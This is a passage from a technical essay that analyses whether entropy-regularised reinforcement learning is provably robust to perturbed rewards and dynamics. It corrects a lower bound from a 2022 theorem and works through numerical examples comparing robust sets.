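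However, comparing the policies' robustness requires testing them against the same adversary. The next table does this for the three softmax policies, using the KL robust set at each temperature.

| Temperature used in training | Worst case, set at 0.5 | Worst case, set at 1 | Worst case, set at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.717 | 1.553 | 1.225 |
| 1 | 1.676 | 1.620 | 1.509 |
| 2 | 1.607 | 1.592 | 1.562 |

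Each policy has the highest worst-case return of the three against the set that matches its training temperature. Against the smallest set, the policy trained at a temperature of 2 is the worst, because it gives up reward to protect against attacks outside that set. Against the largest set, it is the best, and the policy trained at 0.5 loses more than a third of its nominal return. A claim that a higher temperature makes an agent "more robust" therefore needs to specify the set of attacks.

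### What happens at very low and very high temperatures

Ashlag and colleagues separate two quantities that earlier analyses had tended to merge, the temperature and the adversary's budget ε. For a single state, their condition for policy entropy is

$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a e^{\Delta r(a)/\alpha}\Big)\;\le\;\epsilon$$

The left side is a kind of average of the cuts that gives extra weight to the largest ones. Setting ε to zero gives the KL robust set. A positive ε lets the adversary cut rewards without offsetting raises and lowers the guaranteed return by ε. The version for problems with many states averages the condition over the states the policy visits, so the adversary may exceed the budget in some states if it stays under budget in others.

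They prove the two limits for state entropy, where the cuts are to the agent's average reward in each state. The condition becomes a cap of ε on the largest cut as the temperature falls to zero, and on the average cut as the temperature rises without bound. They add that policy entropy appears to behave the same way, and for a single state the algebra is identical, with actions in place of states.

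For example, an adversary might cut arm 1's reward by 0.5 and leave arm 2's unchanged. Near zero temperature, this attack uses 0.5 units of the budget, the size of the largest cut. It uses 0.310 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.281 at 1 and 0.266 at 2, approaching the average cut of 0.25 as the temperature rises further. The same budget therefore covers more attacks at a higher temperature.

Neither limit is very useful for protecting an agent. The low-temperature guarantee requires no entropy, since any policy in the bandit loses at most ε if no reward falls by more than ε. With a budget of 0.5, the best policy always takes arm 1 and has a guaranteed return of 1.5. In the high-temperature limit, the same budget lets the adversary cut arm 1's reward by 100 if it raises arm 2's by 99. Only the uniform policy then has a guaranteed return, which is 1.0, but it chooses between the arms without regard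 to their rewards.

The shape of the robust set changes between these limits. Brekelmans and colleagues plotted it for two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8. At a temperature of 10, its boundary is nearly a straight line, so the adversary can offset a small cut to one action's reward by raising the other's by about the same amount. At low temperatures, the boundary approaches a right angle, so the adversary can barely cut either reward.

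### Temperature as a measure of robustness

Whether a reward change falls within the robust set depends on its direction as well as its size, so even a small change can fall outside the set, and the temperature is not its radius. With no separate budget, cutting one arm's reward by 0.01 without raising the other's falls outside the KL set at every temperature, while raising an arm's reward by 1,000 does not. The guaranteed return also falls as the set grows.

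*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) describes the temperature as "a tunable robustness parameter", but it studies protection against noise in the agent's actions rather than changes in the reward. Its agents have to respect constraints, such as staying out of a dangerous region, and entropy helps by steering their most likely path away from those constraints. The paper supports this with experiments and leaves further theory for later work. Its result concerns the policy's most likely action, whereas the reward theorem guarantees nothing for a deterministic policy with continuous actions and a uniform reference policy.

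Temperature is a training setting, whereas a trained policy's entropy also depends on the rewards. At a temperature of 1, the softmax policy has an entropy of 0.582 nats when the arms are worth 2 and 1, about 0.0005 nats when they are worth 20 and 10, and 0.693 nats when they are worth the same. The limit on cuts to one arm is 0.69 in all three cases, because the condition on the adversary depends on the temperature, not on the policy's entropy.

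Conversely, two policies can have the same entropy but different robust sets. For arms worth 20 and 10, a temperature of 10 brings the entropy back to 0.582 nats but raises the limit on cuts to 6.93. An engineer who uses Haarnoja and colleagues' automatic tuning therefore needs to compare the final temperature with the size of plausible errors in the reward, because the target entropy alone doesn't determine which reward changes the theorem covers.

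*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adjusts the temperature to secure a lower bound on the value of each state, rather than to reach a target entropy, which does not specify a guaranteed level of performance. It makes this adjustment only in the policy evaluation step.

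## Perturbed dynamics: the 2022 lower bound

The proof for altered rewards adds up the adversary's cuts to the reward over the states the agent visits, so it works only if those visits stay the same. An adversary who alters the dynamics changes the visits too. Eysenbach and Levine proved a theorem for this case, which they published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022. This theorem is the main support for the claim that MaxEnt RL is provably robust to a changed environment.

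The theorem's lower bound on the worst-case return is missing a term as printed. Restoring the term makes the bound true, but weakens the guarantee and changes what entropy contributes to it.

### The statement

Let J(π; p, r) stand for the MaxEnt objective of a policy π under dynamics p and reward r, at a temperature of 1 and over episodes of T steps. Theorem 4.2 of Eysenbach and Levine states that, for some budget ε > 0,

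$$\min_{\tilde p\in\tilde{\mathcal P}(\pi)}J(\pi;\tilde p,r)\;\ge\;\exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T\big)$$

The left side is the lowest MaxEnt objective that an adversary can force by replacing p with altered dynamics p̃. The right side uses the nominal dynamics and a different reward, which they call pessimistic:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal H\big(p(\cdot|s,a)\big)$$

The robust set contains all dynamics that satisfy

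$$\mathbb E_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t\log\sum_{a'}\sum_{s'}\frac{p(s'|s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s'|s_t,a')}\Big]\;\le\;\epsilon$$

The left side of this condition is the penalty for the altered dynamics. For each state the agent visits, it adds up one ratio for every combination of action and next state, then takes the logarithm of the sum. A combination contributes 1 if the adversary leaves its probability alone, 2 if the adversary halves it and 0.5 if the adversary doubles it. With continuous states or actions, integrals replace the inner sums.

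The theorem requires positive rewards, because it takes their logarithm, and dynamics with finite entropy. In a continuous state space, the second condition excludes deterministic dynamics, whose entropy is minus infinity, so the theorem does not apply to physics simulators that add no noise.

The robust set depends on the policy because the expectation is over the states that π visits under the nominal dynamics. Changes to the dynamics in states the agent never reaches therefore don't count toward the adversary's budget. Eysenbach and Levine also describe a smaller set that is the same for every policy, which limits the size of the perturbation to ε/T in every state.

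The condition can exclude solid barriers from the robust set. A solid barrier makes some previously possible puck positions impossible, so p̃ is zero where p is positive, and the sum in the condition is infinite. Because the sum covers every available action, it is infinite in any state the agent visits from which some action could push the puck into the barrier, even if the policy never takes that action. The barrier in the pushing task, which motivated the theorem, is therefore outside the robust set. A barrier that let the puck through one time in ten could be inside it.

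The same problem affects Eysenbach and Levine's extension to simultaneous changes in rewards and dynamics, which treats the reward as an extra coordinate of the agent's observation. If an action always gives a reward of 2, an adversary who changes it to 1.5 makes a previously certain outcome impossible, which incurs an infinite penalty. The extension can therefore cover only rewards that are already random.

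### Training on the pessimistic reward

The right side of the theorem's inequality is largest for a policy trained on r̄, not on r. Policies trained on the two rewards can behave very differently.

Suppose an episode has T = 100 steps, and at every step the agent chooses between an action worth 10 and one worth 1, with no effect on later steps. Ordinary MaxEnt RL at a temperature of 1 picks the better action 99.99% of the time. Under the pessimistic reward, the two actions differ by only (log 10)/100, or 0.023, while the entropy bonus keeps its full weight at each step. The factor 1/T has the same effect as raising the temperature to T, so the agent picks the better action only 50.6% of the time.

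The second part of r̄ rewards the agent for unpredictable outcomes. If the action with reward 1 leads to either of two equally good states with equal probability, and the action with reward 10 leads to a single state, the first action gets a bonus of log 2, or 0.693. The agent now takes it 66% of the time, although its reward is a tenth as large. Eysenbach and Levine point out that a designer can ignore this part if the dynamics are equally random everywhere, as with constant additive noise. Otherwise the designer has to estimate the entropy of the dynamics in every state, a requirement they list as a limitation of the theory.

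A designer whose rewards are sometimes negative could add a constant to make them all positive, but the choice of constant affects which policy is best. In a one-step problem with deterministic dynamics, the best policy under r̄ takes each action with probability proportional to its reward. With rewards of 2 and 1, it takes the better action two-thirds of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards lowers this to 52%.

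The theorem therefore does not directly apply to agents trained on the task's usual reward, such as the robot controllers in the paper's experiments.

### How the proof turns dynamics into rewards

The proof starts from the ordinary return under some altered dynamics p̃. With a finite number of actions, entropy is never negative, so a lower bound on the return is also a lower bound on the MaxEnt objective.

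To replace p̃ with p, the proof uses importance weights. An average over altered trajectories equals an average over nominal ones, provided that each trajectory counts in proportion to how much more likely the adversary has made it. Writing Δ for the logarithm of p/p̃ at each transition,

$$\log\mathbb E_{\pi,\tilde p}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\log\mathbb E_{\pi,p}\Big[e^{-\sum_t\Delta_t}\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

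If p̃ also allows transitions that were impossible under p, the left side is larger, because rewards are positive, and the bound still holds.

Jensen's inequality then moves the logarithm inside twice, first past the average over trajectories and then past the average over the steps of an episode:

$$\log\mathbb E_{\pi,\tilde p}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\;\ge\;\log T+\mathbb E_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\frac1T\log r(s_t,a_t)-\Delta_t\Big)\Big]$$

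The right side involves only nominal trajectories. The adversary now subtracts Δ from the reward (1/T) log r, as the earlier adversary subtracted Δr from r.

Next, Eysenbach and Levine replace the limit on the adversary's cost with a penalty equal to that cost. In each state, the adversary minimises log Σ exp(Δ) minus the expected value of Δ. By the duality between log-sum-exp and entropy, the minimum is the joint entropy of the action and the next state, which equals the policy entropy plus the entropy of the dynamics. The entropy of the dynamics is the second part of the pessimistic reward. Taking the exponential of both sides gives the printed theorem.

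### Where the bound loses accuracy

Both uses of Jensen's inequality replace an arithmetic mean with a geometric mean, which is smaller unless all the values are the same. Suppose an agent in a one-step task takes two actions equally often, with rewards of 19 and 1. Its expected return is 10, but the geometric mean is 4.36. The same gap occurs if a single trajectory has a reward of 19 at one step and 1 at the next.

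The bound is weakest for tasks that give almost all their reward at the goal. If the agent receives a reward of 0.001 at each of 90 steps and 1 at each of the last 10, its return is 10.09. Its geometric-mean return, T times the geometric mean of its rewards, is about 0.20. Even without the theorem, the minimum reward of 0.001 per step guarantees a return of 0.10.

Another loss comes from ignoring the requirement that the altered probabilities sum to 1 for each action. Eysenbach and Levine argue that this requirement does not affect the minimum, because adding a suitable constant to Δ for each action makes the probabilities sum to 1. But the constants may differ between actions, and the log-sum-exp runs over all actions at once, so adding them can change its value.

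Suppose a state has two actions and one possible next state, and the policy takes the first action 90% of the time. The next state has probability 1 under any valid dynamics, so Δ must be 0 for both actions, and the penalised expression equals log 2, or 0.693. Without the requirement that the dynamics be valid, the expression's minimum is the policy's entropy, 0.325. This error doesn't invalidate the theorem, because dropping a requirement cannot raise a minimum, so the result is still a lower bound.

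### A test with a constant reward

The error in the printed inequality shows up in a task where the adversary can do nothing. An episode has one step, two actions and one possible next state, and either action pays 10. The policy takes each action half the time. The left side of the theorem is the reward plus the policy entropy:

$$J(\pi;p,r)=10+\log 2=10.69$$

For the right side, the dynamics have no entropy and T is 1, so the pessimistic reward is log 10. Adding the policy entropy and taking the exponential gives

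$$\exp(\log 10+\log 2+\log 1)=20$$

The theorem therefore requires 10.69 to be at least 20. The gap grows quickly with episode length. Over ten such steps, the agent's return is 100 and its MaxEnt objective is 106.9, but the right side is 102,400.

The theorem establishes only that some positive budget ε exists, and that budget may be too small to include any dynamics. In the one-step task, the only possible dynamics require a budget of at least log 2, because each of the two actions contributes a ratio of 1. If ε is below log 2, the robust set is empty and the minimum over it is infinite by convention, so the inequality holds but guarantees nothing.

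The error occurs when the penalty replaces the limit on the adversary. Eysenbach and Levine justify this step with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test for the solution of a constrained problem. These conditions can show that the limited and penalised adversaries choose the same dynamics, but not that the two problems have the same minimum value, because only the second includes the penalty. In the one-step task, the penalty adds log 2 to the exponent, which doubles the right side.

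The paper also treats unchanged dynamics as satisfying the limit for any positive ε. Their Δ is zero everywhere, but the quantity that ε limits is then the logarithm of the number of possible combinations of action and next state. This logarithm is zero only if there is a single combination.

### Restoring the missing term

Weak duality, the part of duality theory that needs no special conditions, repairs the argument. Every member of the robust set costs at most ε, so its cost minus ε is zero or negative. Adding that difference to the adversary's objective can only lower it. Minimising the sum over all possible Δ therefore gives a valid lower bound, which is the entropy found before minus ε:

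$$\min_{\tilde p\in\tilde{\mathcal P}(\pi)}\mathbb E_{\pi,\tilde p}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\;\ge\;\exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T-\epsilon\big)$$

In the one-step task with ε = log 2, the right side is now 10, which equals the agent's return. The corrected bound also holds for every budget that leaves the set non-empty, whereas the original guarantees only that a suitable budget exists.

Ashlag and colleagues, who adapt the proof to state entropy, keep the −ε in the exponent. They also subtract the largest possible entropy from the actual entropy, so their entropy term is never positive.

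The reward theorem has a similar gap of ε between its two sides, but a budget of zero closes it. That is not possible for perturbed dynamics when states and actions are discrete. An adversary can bring the cost of altering rewards down to zero by raising all of them, but it cannot raise all the transition probabilities because they have to add up to 1.

The table applies both bounds to three policies in the one-step task, with ε = log 2.

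| Probability of the first action | Return | MaxEnt objective | Printed bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10.69 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.33 | 13.84 | 6.92 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The corrected bound rises with entropy, but the worst-case return does not. All three policies have a return of 10 whatever the adversary does. The bound is exact for the random policy and loose for the others, so a higher bound does not necessarily mean a more robust policy.

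The bound can rank policies in the wrong order, so maximising it may not maximise the worst-case return. Suppose the two actions give rewards of 2 and 1, and there is still only one possible next state. The policy that maximises the corrected bound takes the better action two-thirds of the time, with a bound of 1.5 and a return of 1.67. A policy that always takes the better action has a bound of 1, but its return is 2, and the adversary cannot reduce that return.

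### Entropy as a smaller deduction

In the printed theorem, one nat of policy entropy per step over ten steps multiplies the guaranteed return by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The corrected formula has the same entropy terms, but the budget always cancels them.

To see why, apply the duality between log-sum-exp and entropy to any genuine dynamics p̃. The expected value of Δ is the KL divergence of the nominal dynamics from the altered ones, so

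$$\text{cost of }\tilde p\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t\mathcal H\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)+\mathcal H\big(p(\cdot|s_t,a_t)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|s_t,a_t)\,\|\,\tilde p(\cdot|s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

Because a KL divergence is never negative, any budget ε large enough to admit even one set of dynamics is at least as large as the total entropy in the exponent. The entropy minus ε is therefore at most zero, so it can lower the bound below the geometric-mean return but cannot raise it above. More entropy makes this reduction smaller.

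Suppose the set is wide enough to contain the nominal dynamics, and every state has N possible combinations of action and next state. Leaving the dynamics unchanged then counts as log N per step toward the limit that defines the set. Since log N is also the largest possible joint entropy, the bound deducts any shortfall from log N at every step, even if the adversary changes nothing. In the table, the policy that takes the first action 90% of the time falls short by 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, which lowers its guarantee from 10 to 6.92.

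An engineer who can estimate the KL divergence directly does not need the entropy terms. The step just after Jensen's inequality already guarantees at least the geometric-mean return multiplied by exp(−KL), where the KL divergence is summed over the episode. The proof uses entropy only afterwards, to convert the budget into an upper bound on the KL divergence. For the same budget, this upper bound is smaller for a policy that spreads its choices, because an adversary who makes a large change to one action affects only the fraction of steps on which the agent takes that action.

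In his plain-language account, Eysenbach advises weighting entropy more heavily to cover a larger set of disturbances. The corrected proof supports this, but only with a lower guarantee. At a temperature of α, a disturbance uses α log Σ(p/p̃)^(1/α) of the adversary's budget in each state, and unchanged dynamics use α log N. If the designer allows the adversary a fixed budget beyond that amount, a higher temperature enlarges the set, by the same argument as for rewards. But the deduction for falling short of maximum entropy is also α times as large.

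For the policy that takes the first action 90% of the time, with a perturbation budget just large enough to allow the unchanged dynamics, the guarantee is 8.32 at a temperature of 0.5, 6.92 at 1 and 4.79 at 2. The policy's actual return is 10 at all three temperatures.

### What Lemma 4.3 says about the budget

Eysenbach and Levine recognised that a theorem promising only "some ε" might have a budget close to zero. Their Lemma 4.3 addresses this by showing that, in discrete state spaces, the budget is at least the policy's total expected entropy over an episode:

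$$\epsilon\;\ge\;T\cdot\mathbb E\big[\mathcal H\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\big)\big]$$

The proof starts from the fact that the adversary's objective is linear in Δ. Some worst-case Δ therefore uses the whole budget, so its cost equals ε. At the minimum of the penalised problem, the exponential of Δ is proportional to the joint probability of the action and the next state. Substituting this into the cost leaves the expected value of −log p̃ − log π. The expected value of the second term is the policy entropy. The first term is nonnegative when states are discrete, so dropping it gives the inequality.

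On this reading, a more random policy has a larger budget and so tolerates larger changes. However, even unchanged dynamics use up part of the budget. In the one-step task, the lemma gives the fifty-fifty policy a minimum budget of log 2 (about 0.693), which is just enough to admit the nominal dynamics and nothing else. The policy that takes the first action 90% of the time has a minimum budget of 0.325. The only possible dynamics require 0.693, so the set is empty when the budget is at that minimum.

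This holds more generally in discrete problems. Any dynamics uses at least as much of the budget as the sum of the policy entropy, the entropy of the dynamics, and the KL divergence from the nominal dynamics. If the budget equals the policy entropy, the entropy of the dynamics and the KL divergence must both be zero, so the adversary cannot alter any transition that the agent makes under the nominal dynamics. The lemma establishes that ε is positive, but not that the set allows any disturbance.

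### The Gaussian example, recomputed

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the set with a one-dimensional system whose state s and action a lie between −10 and 10. The next state is normally distributed with mean As + Ba, where A and B are constants, and standard deviation 1. The adversary shifts the mean by β and raises the standard deviation to √2.

Let x be the distance of the next state from its nominal mean. The normalising constants of the two distributions differ by a factor of √2, and completing the square in the exponent gives

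$$\frac{p}{\tilde p}=\sqrt2\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac14x^2-\tfrac12\beta x+\tfrac14\beta^2\Big)=\sqrt2\;e^{\beta^2/2}\exp\Big(-\tfrac14(x+\beta)^2\Big)$$

The integral of the last exponential over next states is √(4π), as long as the mean is not close to the edge of the range, and integrating over actions multiplies the result by 20. The cost per step is therefore

$$\log\big(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt{4\pi}\cdot20\big)+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\approx4.61+\frac{\beta^2}{2}$$

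The paper uses a factor of 2 instead of √2 and adds another factor of 2 in its last line, so its printed cost is about 5.65 + β²/2.

With either figure, the adversary needs several nats even with no shift in the mean. The entropy of a policy on this range is at most log 20, or 3.00 nats, which only a uniform policy reaches. The minimum budget in Lemma 4.3 is therefore at least 1.61 nats less than the adversary needs with no shift. Adding the nominal dynamics' entropy of 1.42 nats brings the total to at most 4.41 nats, which is still too little.

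By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the penalty on p̃ is smallest when p̃ is proportional to the square root of p. If p is a normal distribution, this p̃ is also normal, with the same mean and twice the variance, which is the adversary in the example with β = 0. The robust set is therefore centred on a noisier system than the one the agent trained on.

The paper's appendix says the cost would be infinite if the adversary kept the original variance, which is true if the next state can be any real number. If next states must stay within the range of length 20, leaving the dynamics unchanged has a cost of log(20 × 20), or 5.99 nats, which is higher than the cost of doubling the variance. Shifting the mean by 1 from the centre of the range has a cost of about 13.5 nats if the adversary adds no noise, and 5.11 nats if it also doubles the variance.

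The appendix does not support the plain-language account, in which the set contains every change that moves the expected next state by less than ε. A pure shift can use far more of the per-step budget ε than a noisy one. With doubled variance, the budget covers shifts up to √(2(ε − 4.61)).

The corrected theorem can still give a guarantee for a noisy shift of 1, using a budget of 5.11 nats per step. For a uniform policy, subtracting the joint entropy of 4.41 leaves a deduction of 0.69 nats, so the guarantee in a one-step task is half the geometric-mean return. The formula sums this deduction over an episode but averages the logarithms of the rewards, so over ten steps the guarantee falls to about a thousandth of the geometric-mean return. A less random policy has a lower guarantee.

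### The usual robust sets

Eysenbach and Levine say they do not know how their set relates to the sets normally used in robust control, such as those based on KL divergence and those of H-infinity control, which limits how much a system can amplify outside disturbances. They add that MaxEnt RL may not be robust to these sets, and that a proof of this would let engineers know which protection not to expect.

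Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) use the standard KL set in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. For every state and action, the adversary may choose any distribution of next states whose KL divergence from the nominal one is at most δ. At δ = 0, this set contains only the nominal dynamics, so the whole budget δ is available for changing the dynamics.

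The dual formula for this set keeps the budget term that the 2022 theorem lost. If V(s') is the value of the next state, the lowest average value that the adversary can force is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_{p}\big[e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\delta\Big\}$$

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier on the budget, and the formula chooses the best λ for the given δ. Eysenbach and Levine's proof fixes λ at 1, which turns the penalty into ordinary entropy. The standard formula contains no policy entropy and depends instead on the values of the possible next states, and so on the reward.

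The two sets also use KL divergence in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues measure the divergence of the altered dynamics from the nominal ones, so their adversary can remove possible outcomes but cannot add new ones. If a barrier removes next states that had a total probability of one half, and the rest keep their relative probabilities, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. With a large enough δ, the adversary can make the worst possible next state certain, and Wang and colleagues prove that the problem then amounts to planning for the worst possible path.

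The constraint in the 2022 theorem limits the KL divergence of the nominal dynamics from the altered ones. The adversary can therefore add outcomes but not remove any, so no finite budget lets it impose the barrier or the worst possible path.

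## Why policy entropy cannot match the worst case over dynamics

The reward theorem is an equality, but the corrected 2022 theorem on altered dynamics gives only a lower bound. A better proof could not turn it into an equality, because Ashlag and colleagues prove that no term computed only from the policy and the nominal dynamics can equal the loss that the worst dynamics cause.

Let Ω(π, p) be a regulariser, meaning a term added to the expected return, that is not zero everywhere. The theorem states that no choice of robust set 𝒫̃(π, p) makes the following equation true for every policy, every nominal dynamics and every reward function:

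$$\min_{\tilde p\in\tilde{\mathcal P}(\pi,p)}\mathbb E_{\pi,\tilde p}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb E_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\Omega(\pi,p)$$

To prove this, suppose such a set exists, and let every action in every state give the same reward c. The return is then c/(1 − γ) under any dynamics, so the two expectations are equal and Ω(π, p) must be zero. This holds for every policy and every nominal dynamics, which contradicts the assumption that Ω is nonzero for some π and p.

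Policy entropy, the KL penalty and state entropy are all regularisers of this kind. The problem does not arise in the reward theorem, because an adversary who can cut rewards can still lower the return of an agent whose reward is constant.

The equation would still fail if constant rewards were excluded. Doubling every reward doubles the return under all dynamics, so it also doubles the worst-case loss. Ω stays the same because it does not depend on the reward, so the loss can equal Ω both before and after the doubling only if both are zero.

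The theorem allows lower bounds. It also compares returns rather than policies, so an entropy-regularised policy could still be the most robust one in a particular task, though this is not true in general. For example, if two actions are worth 2 and 1 and lead to the same next state, the most robust policy always takes the better action, while the MaxEnt policy at a temperature of 1 takes it 73% of the time.

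### Rare, very bad outcomes

Ashlag and colleagues' second negative result concerns conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction β of episodes. This is also a worst case, because it equals the lowest expected return if an adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/β. (The definition printed in the paper averages the best outcomes instead, but the proof uses the worst.)

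For every temperature above zero, every β between 0 and 1 and every number M, there is an environment in which the regularised policy's CVaR is at least M lower than the ordinary policy's. This holds for both policy entropy and state entropy.

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action that always returns 10 and a gamble that returns −90 with probability 0.2 and 34.9 otherwise, for an average of 9.92. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent always picks the safe action. At a temperature of 1, the MaxEnt agent gambles 48% of the time, so it gets −90 in nearly 10% of episodes. Its average return is 9.96, but over the worst 5% of episodes it averages −90, compared with 10 for the ordinary agent.

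Changing the gamble's outcomes to −990 and 259.9 leaves its average at 9.92, so both agents behave as before, but the MaxEnt agent now averages −990 over the worst 5%. The construction keeps the agent gambling about half the time at lower temperatures by moving the gamble's average closer to 10.

The ordinary agent is safe here only because the safe action has the higher average. If the gamble returned 35.1 instead of 34.9, its average would be 10.08 and the ordinary agent would always gamble. Over the worst 20% of episodes, the ordinary agent would then average −90, while the MaxEnt agent would average −42. Neither objective accounts for the spread of outcomes, so the theorem shows that entropy can make tail outcomes much worse, not that it usually does.

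Entropy can also lower the average return when there is no adversary, as Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. In their example, an agent first moves to one of two states. In the good state, a tenth of the action range earns 1 and the rest loses 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1. The best policy goes to the good state and picks an action that earns 1. At a temperature of 1, the optimal MaxEnt policy goes to the bad state about 58% of the time, because it can act at random there without losing any more reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding such states to any task with continuous actions can make the MaxEnt policy behave in any way at a chosen state, without changing the ordinary optimal policy.

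### A penalty that depends on future value

An exact penalty for uncertain dynamics has to depend on what the agent stands to lose. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) derive one in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, which Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) extend in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. Let v(s) be a policy's worst-case return from state s onwards. It satisfies

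$$v(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big]-\|\pi(\cdot|s)\|\,\big(b_r+\gamma\,b_p\|v\|\big)$$

The double bars denote the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The radii b_r and b_p limit how much the rewards and dynamics can change, measured in this norm. The norm of the policy is 1 if it is deterministic and 1/√n if it chooses evenly among n actions, so this penalty also favours randomness. But the dynamics part of the penalty is multiplied by the norm of v, so it grows with the size of the returns.

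The result assumes a rectangular robust set in which all actions in a state share one budget. If the adversary changes the next-state probabilities by Δp, the agent's expected future value changes by Σ π(a)Δp(s'|a)v(s'). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest possible fall is the radius times the norms of π and v. Applying this in every state gives the formula.

The radius b_p must also be small enough for repeated updates to converge. With 100 states and a discount factor of 0.99, it must be below about 0.001.

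To check their formula, Derman and colleagues used it and a standard robust solver to evaluate a uniform policy on a 5 × 5 maze. The values matched, and the formula took 0.02 seconds compared with the solver's 54.8. They also trained a simulated Mars rover on a 10 × 10 grid, and it held up better than an ordinary agent as its moves became more random. The rover's adversary had a separate budget for each action, so randomising offered no protection. The radii were also the same everywhere, so the penalty lowered every reward by the same amount. A uniform reduction can change the best policy only by changing how long episodes last, so the rover test is weak evidence for the theory.

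### Making the altered probabilities add up to 1

This formula fails the constant-reward test too. If every state has the same value, changing the dynamics cannot hurt the agent, but the norm of v is still positive. Derman and colleagues do not require the altered probabilities to add up to 1, so their adversary can lower the total, which has the same effect as sometimes ending the episode early.

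Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, call this unrealistic and require each action's probability changes to add up to zero. In the penalty, this replaces the norm of v with its spread around the mean:

$$\kappa(v)=\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\big(v(s')-\bar v\big)^2}$$

If the nominal dynamics rule out some next states, the method can also stop the adversary from adding them. In that case, the spread covers only the states the agent can reach.

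Suppose an agent makes one decision, which leads to a good state worth 10 or a bad state worth 0. Each of two actions leads to the good state with probability 0.8. With a radius of 0.141, the adversary can move a probability of 0.1 from the good state to the bad one for a single action. If the agent always takes that action, its return falls from 8 to 7. If it takes each action half the time, the adversary's best attack is to move 0.071 for each, and the return falls only to 7.29. The formula gives the same results, with κ(v) = 7.07 and policy norms of 1 and 0.707.

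In the table, the agent always takes the same action, while the values of the two next states vary. The last column uses the KL penalty with a temperature of 1 and a uniform reference policy.

| Values of the good and bad states | Nominal return | True worst case | Estimate using the norm of v | Estimate using the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 8 | 7 | 6.59 | 7.31 |
| 20 and 10 | 18 | 17 | 14.84 | 17.31 |
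| 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9.31 |
| 100 and 0 | 80 | 70 | 65.86 | 79.31 |

The true loss is 1, 1, 0 and 10 across the four rows, and the spread κ(v) matches it in each. The KL penalty is 0.69 in every row, so no single temperature could make it match all four losses.

Randomising helps in this example because the adversary has to divide its budget between the actions. If each action had its own budget, the adversary could lower both probabilities by 0.1, and every policy would get 7. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the worst dynamics differ from the nominal ones by a rank-one change. In the example, this means the adversary shifts probability from the good state to the bad one for both actions, in proportion to how often the agent takes each.

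The best robust policy is usually not a softmax. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with the Euclidean norm, the best robust policy gives each action a probability proportional to how far its value exceeds a threshold. It never takes actions below the threshold, whereas a softmax policy takes every action at least occasionally. If the second action led to the good state with probability 0.75, the best policy would take the first action 69% of the time and guarantee 7.09, compared with 7.00 for always taking the first action and 7.04 for choosing evenly.

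Future value also matters when the adversary is penalised for altering the dynamics rather than held to a fixed limit. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) proves that such problems are equivalent to maximising a risk-sensitive measure of return. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) credits Takayuki Osogami with an earlier case, which links a KL penalty on altered dynamics to an exponential utility function that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

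Other methods search for the worst dynamics directly. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) does this in each round of training and also penalises the KL divergence from the previous round's policy, which keeps each update small. The policies converge to the best robust policy for the problem without the KL penalty, so the robustness comes from the search over dynamics.

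### Norm-ball rewards and entropy rewards

The difference between the norm penalty and entropy also matters when only the rewards are uncertain. The norm penalty corresponds to a ball around the nominal rewards. Unlike the KL set, this ball lets the adversary lower one reward without raising another.

The ball limits reward increases and the KL set does not, but this difference matters less to the comparison than it seems to. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a general formula for the reward set that corresponds to any convex penalty. For the norm penalty, the formula gives a larger set than the ball. This larger set allows unlimited increases and limits only the norm of the decreases, but it has the same worst case as the ball.

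In the bandit with rewards of 2 and 1, the two sets favour different policies:

| Policy | Guarantee, ball of radius 0.5 | Guarantee, KL set at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take arm 1 | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| Softmax at temperature 1 | 1.34 | 1.62 |

A designer who fears that a reward is simply too high would choose the ball, and here that means not randomising at all.

Derman and colleagues built a smaller set for the KL penalty, in which the adversary can cut each action's reward by at most α log(π/π0), so the limits depend on the policy. They argue that the larger set of Brekelmans and colleagues could make approximate solvers too cautious. The ball, by contrast, is the same for every policy, so it allows policies to be compared fairly.

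### State entropy and widespread disturbances

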